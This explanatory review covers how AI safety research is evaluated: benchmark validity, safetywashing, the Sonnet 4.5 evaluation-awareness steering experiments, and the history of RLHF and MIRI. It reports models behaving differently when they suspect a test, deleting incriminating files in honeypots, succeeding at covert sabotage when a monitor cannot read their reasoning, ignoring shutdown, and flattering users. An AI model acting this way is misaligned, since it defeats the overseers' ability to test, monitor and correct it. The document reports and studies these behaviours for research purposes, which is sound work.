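Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit is limited to difficult problems. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%. Together they see 10,000 results per round, enough to measure a success rate to within about half a point, so a difference of 2.5 points soon becomes obvious.

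Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference, the fully connected group found the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is, and reports several experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups of people with a difficult search. Limiting information still seems a poor remedy for AI research, because it deprives people of evidence when evidence is scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues, who make this point, would prefer that some researchers keep testing both options, or that the field demand more data before giving up on one.

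Zollman's model also leaves out the main uncertainty in the two-method example. Each drug in the model has a fixed success rate, whereas an AI method improves as people work on it, so a benchmark may show beyond doubt that A is better today but little about how good B could become. In both cases, though, once everyone has left an approach, nobody produces the evidence that might bring them back.

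Research on stomach ulcers is the standard example of wrongly dropping a losing approach. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel prize in 2005. Historians dispute how many people were still pursuing the bacterial theory by 1954, so Palmer's study may have changed less than the usual story implies. The theory may already have been in decline, as neural network research was before *Perceptrons*.

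### Why famous comebacks mislead

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the biological term exaptation for ideas that become important in a role nobody planned for them. In early mammals, for example, bones from the jaw became part of the ear. Similarly, graphics processors were developed for video games and later used for neural networks. Researchers designed the neural network U-Net to mark out structures in medical images, and it later became the core of many image generators. Lotfi and colleagues argue that judging research mainly by benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because fewer ideas survive long enough for researchers to find later uses for them.

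One of their cases is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes sequences such as speech or text. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. The field was turning to support vector machines, and the paper gathered citations slowly for about a decade. LSTMs later powered widely used voice assistants.

Such stories make early abandonment look like a common and serious mistake, but they are a biased sample. Suppose a field drops 100 approaches, five of which would have succeeded with another decade of work. Historians will write about any of the five that are revived, but hardly anyone will write about the other 95. A reader who knows only the comebacks will greatly overestimate the chance that the next losing approach deserves more money. Estimating that chance properly would require listing every approach the field dropped in a given year and tracking what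 happened to each.

A comeback also doesn't prove that dropping the approach was a mistake. More funding for neural translation in 1997, for example, could not have bought the data and computers it needed. In such cases, a field may do best to keep a few people working on the approach on a small budget, then expand when conditions change. This is roughly what happened with neural networks.

Lotfi and colleagues admit that all their examples eventually succeeded and that nobody can observe the discoveries a field has missed. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a neglected idea, unlike an extinct species, may survive in a library, as their own history of backpropagation shows. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the mathematics in a 1970 master's thesis in Finnish that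 did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1974 thesis while working on political forecasting. The method became popular in 1986, although no protected community of neural network researchers had worked on it throughout. But Lotfi and colleagues are right that somebody had to know both fields to make the connection, and neglect can leave nobody who does.

### Tests for a particular case

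The definition of premature abandonment can be written as an inequality. Dropping an approach is premature if

$$q\,(G-R) > c$$

where $q$ is the chance, on the evidence then available, that it would succeed in the time left, and $G$ is what success would be worth. $R$ is the part of that value the field could still get by stopping now and restarting later. The cost of continuing, $c$, includes what the same people would have achieved elsewhere. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but five tests help to estimate them.

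| Test | Reason to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the task | The benchmark measures something the approach was not meant to do | The benchmark measures the approach's main purpose |
| Equal resources | The winner had more tuning, data or suitable hardware | The approach lost with equal resources, at several levels of effort |
| Fixable or fundamental flaw | Someone can describe a repair and a way to test it | A proof or a series of failed repairs counts against the core idea |
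| Time left | The field can wait for the approach to improve | The field needs an answer before the approach could catch up |
| Cost of restarting | Skills and tools would disappear | A new team could soon pick up the work from papers and code |

The tests of fit and equal resources show how much a defeat should reduce $q$. Many early researchers had wanted to explain how people think, and the success of deep search in chess was weak evidence about that, though it was strong evidence about how to win games. The first DARPA speech contest fails the test of equal resources because only Byblos had trained on the speakers used in the test.

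The type of flaw is harder to judge. The perceptron's flaw was fundamental in a single-layer machine, but adding layers could fix it in principle. In 1969, though, nobody knew when a good way to train multilayer machines would appear. A funder might reasonably have set $q$ low and still paid a few people to look for a training method.

Both $q$ and $G$ depend on the time horizon. In the two-method example, B's prospects are excellent over ten years but worthless over one year. Supporters and critics of an approach may therefore agree about its quality but disagree about whether to continue it, because they expect to need the answer at different times.

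$R$ depends on how hard it is to restart the approach. If restarting is easy, $R$ is close to $G$ and there is little reason to continue now. Published code and data help, but people are harder to replace. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* notes that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and stresses the importance of well-planned training and recruitment. Even an easy restart needs somebody to suggest it, which is unlikely when the approach's last published score is 30 points behind the leader's.

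All five tests apply to a field as a whole. A single laboratory can be right to leave an approach that the field should keep, especially if other groups are still working on it. Its departure matters more if the laboratory employed most of the experts or built the tools that everyone else uses.

### What the remedies would cost

Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately by different criteria, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already does part of this by judging papers on correctness and significance, without requiring a benchmark gain. The change would take little effort, but the choice of criteria matters. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* argues that deliberately seeking novel approaches is not necessarily the best way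 to make discoveries. Reviewers could also consider how much a method has improved for the effort spent on it, as long as they remember that weak methods often improve easily.

Another proposal is a partial lottery. Reviewers would reject poor submissions, accept outstanding ones and choose at random among those they rate about equally, as some research funders already do. Lotfi and colleagues argue that reviewers short of time rely too heavily on benchmark results, which are easy to check. If all reviewers do this, adding more of them doesn't remove the bias, but choosing at random partly does. It also sacrifices little quality, because the submissions were nearly equal anyway. Because the lottery covers only submissions with similar ratings, it can't help an approach that every reviewer rates far below the others.

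That approach needs protected funding, which is the most expensive remedy. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish "sleeping beauties", neglected papers that later prove important, from papers that deserve neglect. They therefore propose support for a limited period, followed by checks on what it produced. Funders would probably have to pay for this because researchers, as in Acemoglu's model, have little incentive to do it themselves.

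Lotfi and colleagues think the risk is worth taking, particularly because they believe safety differs from capability in ways that make its benchmarks less trustworthy. If they are wrong, they say, the field will only lose some efficiency. This estimate is too optimistic for a small field with a deadline, where moving two people out of ten to a hopeless method could delay something that works. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures to preserve diversity can do harm if they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Lotfi and colleagues cite Zollman's 2007 result in support of their proposals, but not the later finding that it holds only for hard problems. They also report no trial in which such measures led to more discoveries.

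When time is short, a brief trial is easier to defend than permanent protection, if the funder decides in advance what result would end the trial. In the two-method example, the funder could stop supporting B if it gained less than about six points in the first year. A real funder would have to allow for noisy scores and slow starts, and might have to choose a threshold before anyone knew what normal progress looked like. A funder who can't afford even a trial can pay to keep the code, data and records of failed repairs usable, so that a later team could start from B's score of 50.

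## What counts as winning when the goal is safety?

A funder who plans to end a trial when the score rises too slowly needs a score that measures the right thing. Speech recognition researchers could count the wrong words in a transcript, and a system with fewer wrong words was more useful. Alignment has no measure that direct. Its benchmarks measure things like how often a model refuses harmful requests, and researchers have to argue separately that a higher score means a safer system.

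### Does safety have right answers?

Lotfi and colleagues think safety differs in kind from capability, because whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people must work out together and keep renegotiating. By contrast, whether a photograph shows a bird is a fact about the photograph, and Go players know the rules before they start. Researchers have several conflicting definitions of alignment and haven't settled what interpretability requires. If they organise such a field around benchmarks, Lotfi and colleagues argue, they will make fast progress towards whichever measure caught on first.

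One of their examples is a proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that common standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict who will default on a loan. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 500 would default in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups the program flags 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It is fair by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 reliable applicants in the first group (20%) and only 40 of the 800 in the second (5%). When groups default at different rates, no program that wrongly flags some reliable applicants can equalise all three figures, and more data won't settle which of them ought to be equal.

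Once somebody has chosen a figure, measuring it is routine. People also made choices about how to test bird recognition when they picked ImageNet's categories and allowed five guesses per picture. Lotfi and colleagues accept that questions about capability and safety can both be stated precisely, and that safety can be measured. Their better argument is that decades of use gave researchers confidence that higher capability scores meant more useful systems, and nobody has comparable evidence about refusal rates or bias scores.

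Some safety questions also have definite answers. Researchers can train a secret or a bad habit into a model, then score other people's methods by whether they find it. Models given deliberate flaws like these are called model organisms. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several that behave differently when they are being tested. The researchers who train such a model know how it behaves the rest of the time, so they can tell whether a method for exposing that behavior works.

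Planted flaws may still differ from ones that arise by accident. A method might find every planted flaw by detecting traces of the extra training, then miss a natural one. But this is an ordinary empirical worry, like whether ImageNet winners would do badly on other pictures. The distinction between facts and negotiated standards therefore applies much more to choosing goals than to scoring methods.

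### Safetywashing

A different problem is that a safety score may mostly reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of models. They first gave each model a capability score, using its results on 12 general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that test's mean and standard deviation across models, the score is

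$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,\frac{B_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Principal component analysis finds the weights $w_j$ that spread the models out most. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then reversed some of the safety scales so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

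For comparison, the math sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82%, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
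| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Material for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Bias, in questions with a clear answer | BBQ, disambiguated | 77% |
| Bias, in questions without one | BBQ, ambiguous | −37% |
| Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Three attacks on HarmBench | −28% to −43% |
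| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

About half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could improve its results on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Most of the bias and jailbreak tests did not track capability in this way. Benchmarks with a strong negative correlation with capability can't be used for safetywashing either, since more capable models do worse on them.

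The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark passes. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for bad calibration to a penalty for being uncertain or wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores better, at about 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the first term, the correlation was 20%.

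These correlations are strong evidence against treating a company's TruthfulQA score as a safety result, but weaker evidence against the research agendas behind the benchmarks. A test that tracks capability can still fairly compare two methods applied to the same model, because both start from the same level of capability. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon rules like using the same model once a benchmark becomes popular, and give research on corrupted images as an example.

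Ren and colleagues' treatment of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is less convincing. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Such an experiment would naturally measure how often the person ends up with the right answer. Ren and colleagues measured how often the model did, so their analysis covers the questions but not the supervision experiments they were meant for.

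### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed. Safety benchmarks often didn't, and for refusal and bias the correlations were frequently around zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are badly made.

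In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When Desai and colleagues separated the tests graded by another language model from the rest, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

One question in the bias benchmark BBQ mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to know. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

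Tests of AI agents have similar problems. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.527\times 1}{0.527+1}\approx 0.690$$

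*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. Another test, AgentHarm, gives an agent credit for safety if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe, got the highest score of the 18 models tested, but this is weak evidence that it was the safest.

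Wang and colleagues didn't find that capability generally explained safety scores. More capable models did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison to 40 models. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so a benchmark slightly below their 40% threshold may not differ from one slightly above it.

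Most safety benchmarks test something simpler than the situations people worry about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% used a single exchange with the model. Only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the test it recognised

All these benchmarks rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic had reason to doubt this. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that each give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing a company's secrets and can delete the evidence while nobody is logging file changes. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4,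 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none.

But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the model might have learned to behave well, to recognise this kind of test, or both.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each word. They looked for directions in this space that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, including a feature that they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they recorded the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". They then pushed the model the opposite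 way at every word:

$$h' = h-\alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

| Test | Unaltered model wrote that it suspected a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour with suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
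| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced the model's written suspicions in the honeypots, but only some led to misbehaviour. Pushing along ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so it was probably not just a result of disturbing the model. In one example Anthropic published, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without any written reasoning about whether it should.

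The maximum of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the push to make the effects visible, so it shouldn't be taken as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The push may also have damaged the model's reasoning, and some directions may have carried ideas about ethics along with ideas about fiction. But the suppression was only partial, so the figure isn't an upper limit.

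Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. The sabotage results support this, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 stayed far below that even when its recognition of tests was suppressed. With the same suppression, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests. But suppression also worked better on the earlier version, almost entirely removing its written suspicions that it was being tested, which may account for part of the difference.

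Outside testers found mixed evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found no strategic deception, but could not rule out that test recognition was part of the reason. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it could not have known it was being tested.

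Models have continued to recognise when they are being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results from three families of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always write this down. The problem isn't limited to one company. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found test recognition among 37 openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this recognition is present before fine-tuning, which then strengthens it.

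Better tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. But tests with real-world access carry their own risk. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes several evaluations that spilled into the real world, including one that the institute had deliberately given internet access. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said their common failure was that nobody was monitoring them.

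### What a win or a loss says about an agenda

An alignment method can win on safety benchmarks simply by making models more capable. A training technique that improves performance in general will also raise scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, and its developers may get credit for safety research. Testing rival methods on the same model and reporting capability alongside safety would expose many of these cases.

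A method can also win because it suits a flawed test. If two training methods are compared on the honeypots, one that teaches a model to recognise honeypots may outscore one that teaches it to behave well everywhere. The lower-scoring method could be the better one, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

Agendas aimed at future systems are harder to test fairly. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5, a model gets secret instructions to carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one while a second model monitors it. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 always gave itself away, and it succeeded only about 1.5% of the time, because the monitor made mistakes. When its reasoning was hidden, it succeeded 43% of the time. A method for catching saboteurs from their internal activations might be meant for a time when written reasoning is no longer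 reliable. But on today's models, reading the reasoning leaves almost no room for improvement, so the new method would look pointless even if it eventually became necessary.

Researchers can hide the reasoning to make the test harder, as Anthropic did, but a model told to commit sabotage may not resemble one that does so for its own reasons. Tests can also stop working when models change. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real motives relied on subtle misbehaviour that its recent models rarely show, so it had no usable test of this for Sonnet 4.5.

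Such agendas still need measurement. Researchers without any measure can deceive themselves for years, because they can find a plausible argument for almost any conclusion. Ren and colleagues list reasonable-sounding arguments for and against several safety agendas, but these arguments did not reliably predict which benchmarks would turn out to track capability. Wang and colleagues nearly misled themselves even with data. In their first seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records seemed to trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

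Researchers usually compromise by using a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a safety goal nobody can measure yet. Losing on a proxy task should count heavily against an agenda if its supporters agreed beforehand that the task was a good substitute. If they didn't, they should be able to name a task they would accept, such as finding a planted flaw, and a result that would change their minds. Supporters can ask for a better test if the first was unfair, but if they reject every possible test, funders have little reason to keep paying for the work.

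## How did the success of large language models reorder alignment research?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent most of the 2010s on alignment research that had no proxy task. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent system would be more moral, but soon decided that this was wrong. The institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to its 2024 strategy update. Two decades later, most alignment researchers work on large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, and MIRI mainly campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development.

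### The mathematics of agents

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014. According to the extract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI believed that theoretical work could start immediately and would make aligned systems easier to design later. The agenda became known as agent foundations. Textbook decision theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about its own design.

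One problem concerned an AI that builds a successor. Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will do the same. The AI would like to conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. If $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable", it wants to accept $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$. But Löb's theorem says that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

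where $T$ is the AI's system of proof. An AI that accepted the principle for every $P$ could therefore prove anything, including $0=1$. It needs some weaker form of trust, and MIRI's researchers looked for one.

They had more success with logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

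This work was meant to produce "deconfusion" rather than a working AI system. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes deconfusion as reaching the point where people could think about alignment "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, admitted that outsiders would have to judge the work mostly from abstract arguments.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives Soares's forecasts and later ratings of the institute's own progress, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable").

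| Topic | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors in a system's design | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying human values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Four of the ten forecasts were wrong by two points or more, which is unsurprising for basic research. The lowest scores are more informative, because the team gave them to its progress on error tolerance and human values, the topics closest to making an actual system safe. But the ratings are the team's own opinion of its largest result in each area, so nobody could use them to compare agent foundations with another agenda.

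### Two alternatives from 2016

In a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano argued that researchers should work on aligning AI built by ordinary machine learning. Christiano thought people might reach human-level AI by scaling up and combining known techniques, without discovering anything fundamental about how intelligence works. If so, researchers already had rough versions of the systems they needed to align and could begin experiments. Finding that such systems could not be aligned would also be useful, because it would give developers a reason to coordinate or slow down.

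The argument held as long as prosaic AI was likely enough, and the work practical enough, to deserve more attention than it was getting, even if prosaic AI was not the most likely outcome. Soares took the opposite view in 2018, expecting that AI built on principles similar to those of the day would be too opaque to align in practice. The disagreement was about what future AI would look like and whether anyone could make it safe, and a contest between existing methods could not settle either question.

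Also in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers write down. In this paper, a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer what the person wants from their actions. One result was that an imperfect demonstration of a task may teach the robot more about the goal than a perfect one.

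The group's follow-up paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, shows why a robot's uncertainty might make it safer. Let $U$ be the value to the person of an action the robot is considering. The robot can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows $U$ and chooses rationally, waiting is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

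Suppose the utility $U$ of a robot's action is $+10$ with 60% probability and $-10$ otherwise. Acting at once yields 2 on average, but letting a person review the action first yields 6, because the person blocks it when $U$ is negative. The advantage of waiting disappears when the robot is certain of $U$, and it can reverse if the person makes mistakes. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot with a faulty model of people's preferences may ignore a command to shut down.

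Research on assistance games, in which a robot helps a person without knowing their goal, had produced mathematics and small experiments. It was hard to scale because the robot had to plan over every goal the person might have and needed a good model of how people choose actions. Language models made it easier to find out what someone wanted, since people could simply tell them. Work on assistance games continues on a small scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and it reduced the number of actions people had to take.

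### Learning from human feedback

Christiano's approach produced its most influential method the following year. Christiano (2017), working with Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each pair. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

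In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, so that

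$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers with high scores. The main objective for the adjusted model $\pi$ was to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

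where $\pi_0$ is the model after the first step. The second term penalises the new model for moving far from the old one. Without it, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly but people dislike.

### A small model beats GPT-3

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few examples of good answers in its prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

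GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so if someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. The small model knew no more than GPT-3 but was better at following instructions, so the comparison showed how much of a model's ability was wasted when it did not carry out requests. Even for the largest model, the reinforcement learning used to fix this took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

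InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 was real but limited. GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions, and InstructGPT's lead shrank when the researchers gave GPT-3 a better prompt. When working from a given text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it did no better on tests of bias, and when users asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Writing toxic text on request still counts as aligned if alignment only means doing what users ask.

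The result also depended on people being able to tell which answer was better. Even on these everyday requests, two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about systems whose work people can't check, or systems that behave well only because someone is grading them.

Agent foundations and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had nothing to enter in this contest, but they lost ground because the result made Christiano's alternative more attractive. It suggested that alignment research on ordinary models could produce measurable gains within months and improve a product. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released that November, and other developers adopted the method.

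### What came after

Later methods changed where the feedback comes from and how training uses it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. The model $\pi^*$ that maximises the objective above satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula for predicting preferences uses only the difference between two scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and researchers can train the language model directly on people's choices.

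Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced many human judgements about harmful answers with those of a model that applies written principles. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) taught models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trained them to reason about the rules before answering. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly base rewards on checks a computer can run, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards make models much more capable, but they don't indicate what a model should refuse to do.

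Human approval has known weaknesses as a target. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers now generally combine several kinds of feedback. The details of the 2022 recipe are therefore out of date, but developers still use its basic idea of learning a target from judgements instead of writing it down.

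### Why MIRI changed course

AI progress was affecting MIRI's plans well before ChatGPT. In 2016 MIRI assigned half its team to a new agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems. In its 2017 update, MIRI listed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, among its reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, sooner than before. It concluded that existing techniques met "surprisingly few obstacles" when researchers scaled them up. It added that shorter timelines changed which research was likely to produce results in time.

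That might have led MIRI towards Christiano's approach, but its main new programme, begun in 2017, looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. In 2018 Soares gave several reasons: the new work could use good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician, MIRI had more money, and many of its staff were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". Soares warned that the new algorithms "are not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", but wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon.

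Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was that they were "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be".

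Lack of money does not explain the failure. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a $3.75m grant, and MIRI's annual spending rose from about $1.75m in 2016 to more than $7.4m in 2020. A benchmark defeat does not explain the failure either, because the programme had not competed on any benchmark. The 2020 statement appeared months after GPT-3 but does not mention it. MIRI kept much of the research secret, so outsiders can't judge which of Soares's explanations is right.

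Agent foundations continued alongside the failed programme, with the same number of staff. Language models had a clearer role in MIRI's next decision, to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out these priorities in a 2024 strategy update, and the first development he listed was that "GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of us expected". A poll of most of MIRI's researchers the previous autumn had produced a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

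The update also reported that the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. MIRI was therefore leaving research partly because outreach had become more promising. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had a greater comparative advantage in research, which could also support regulation.

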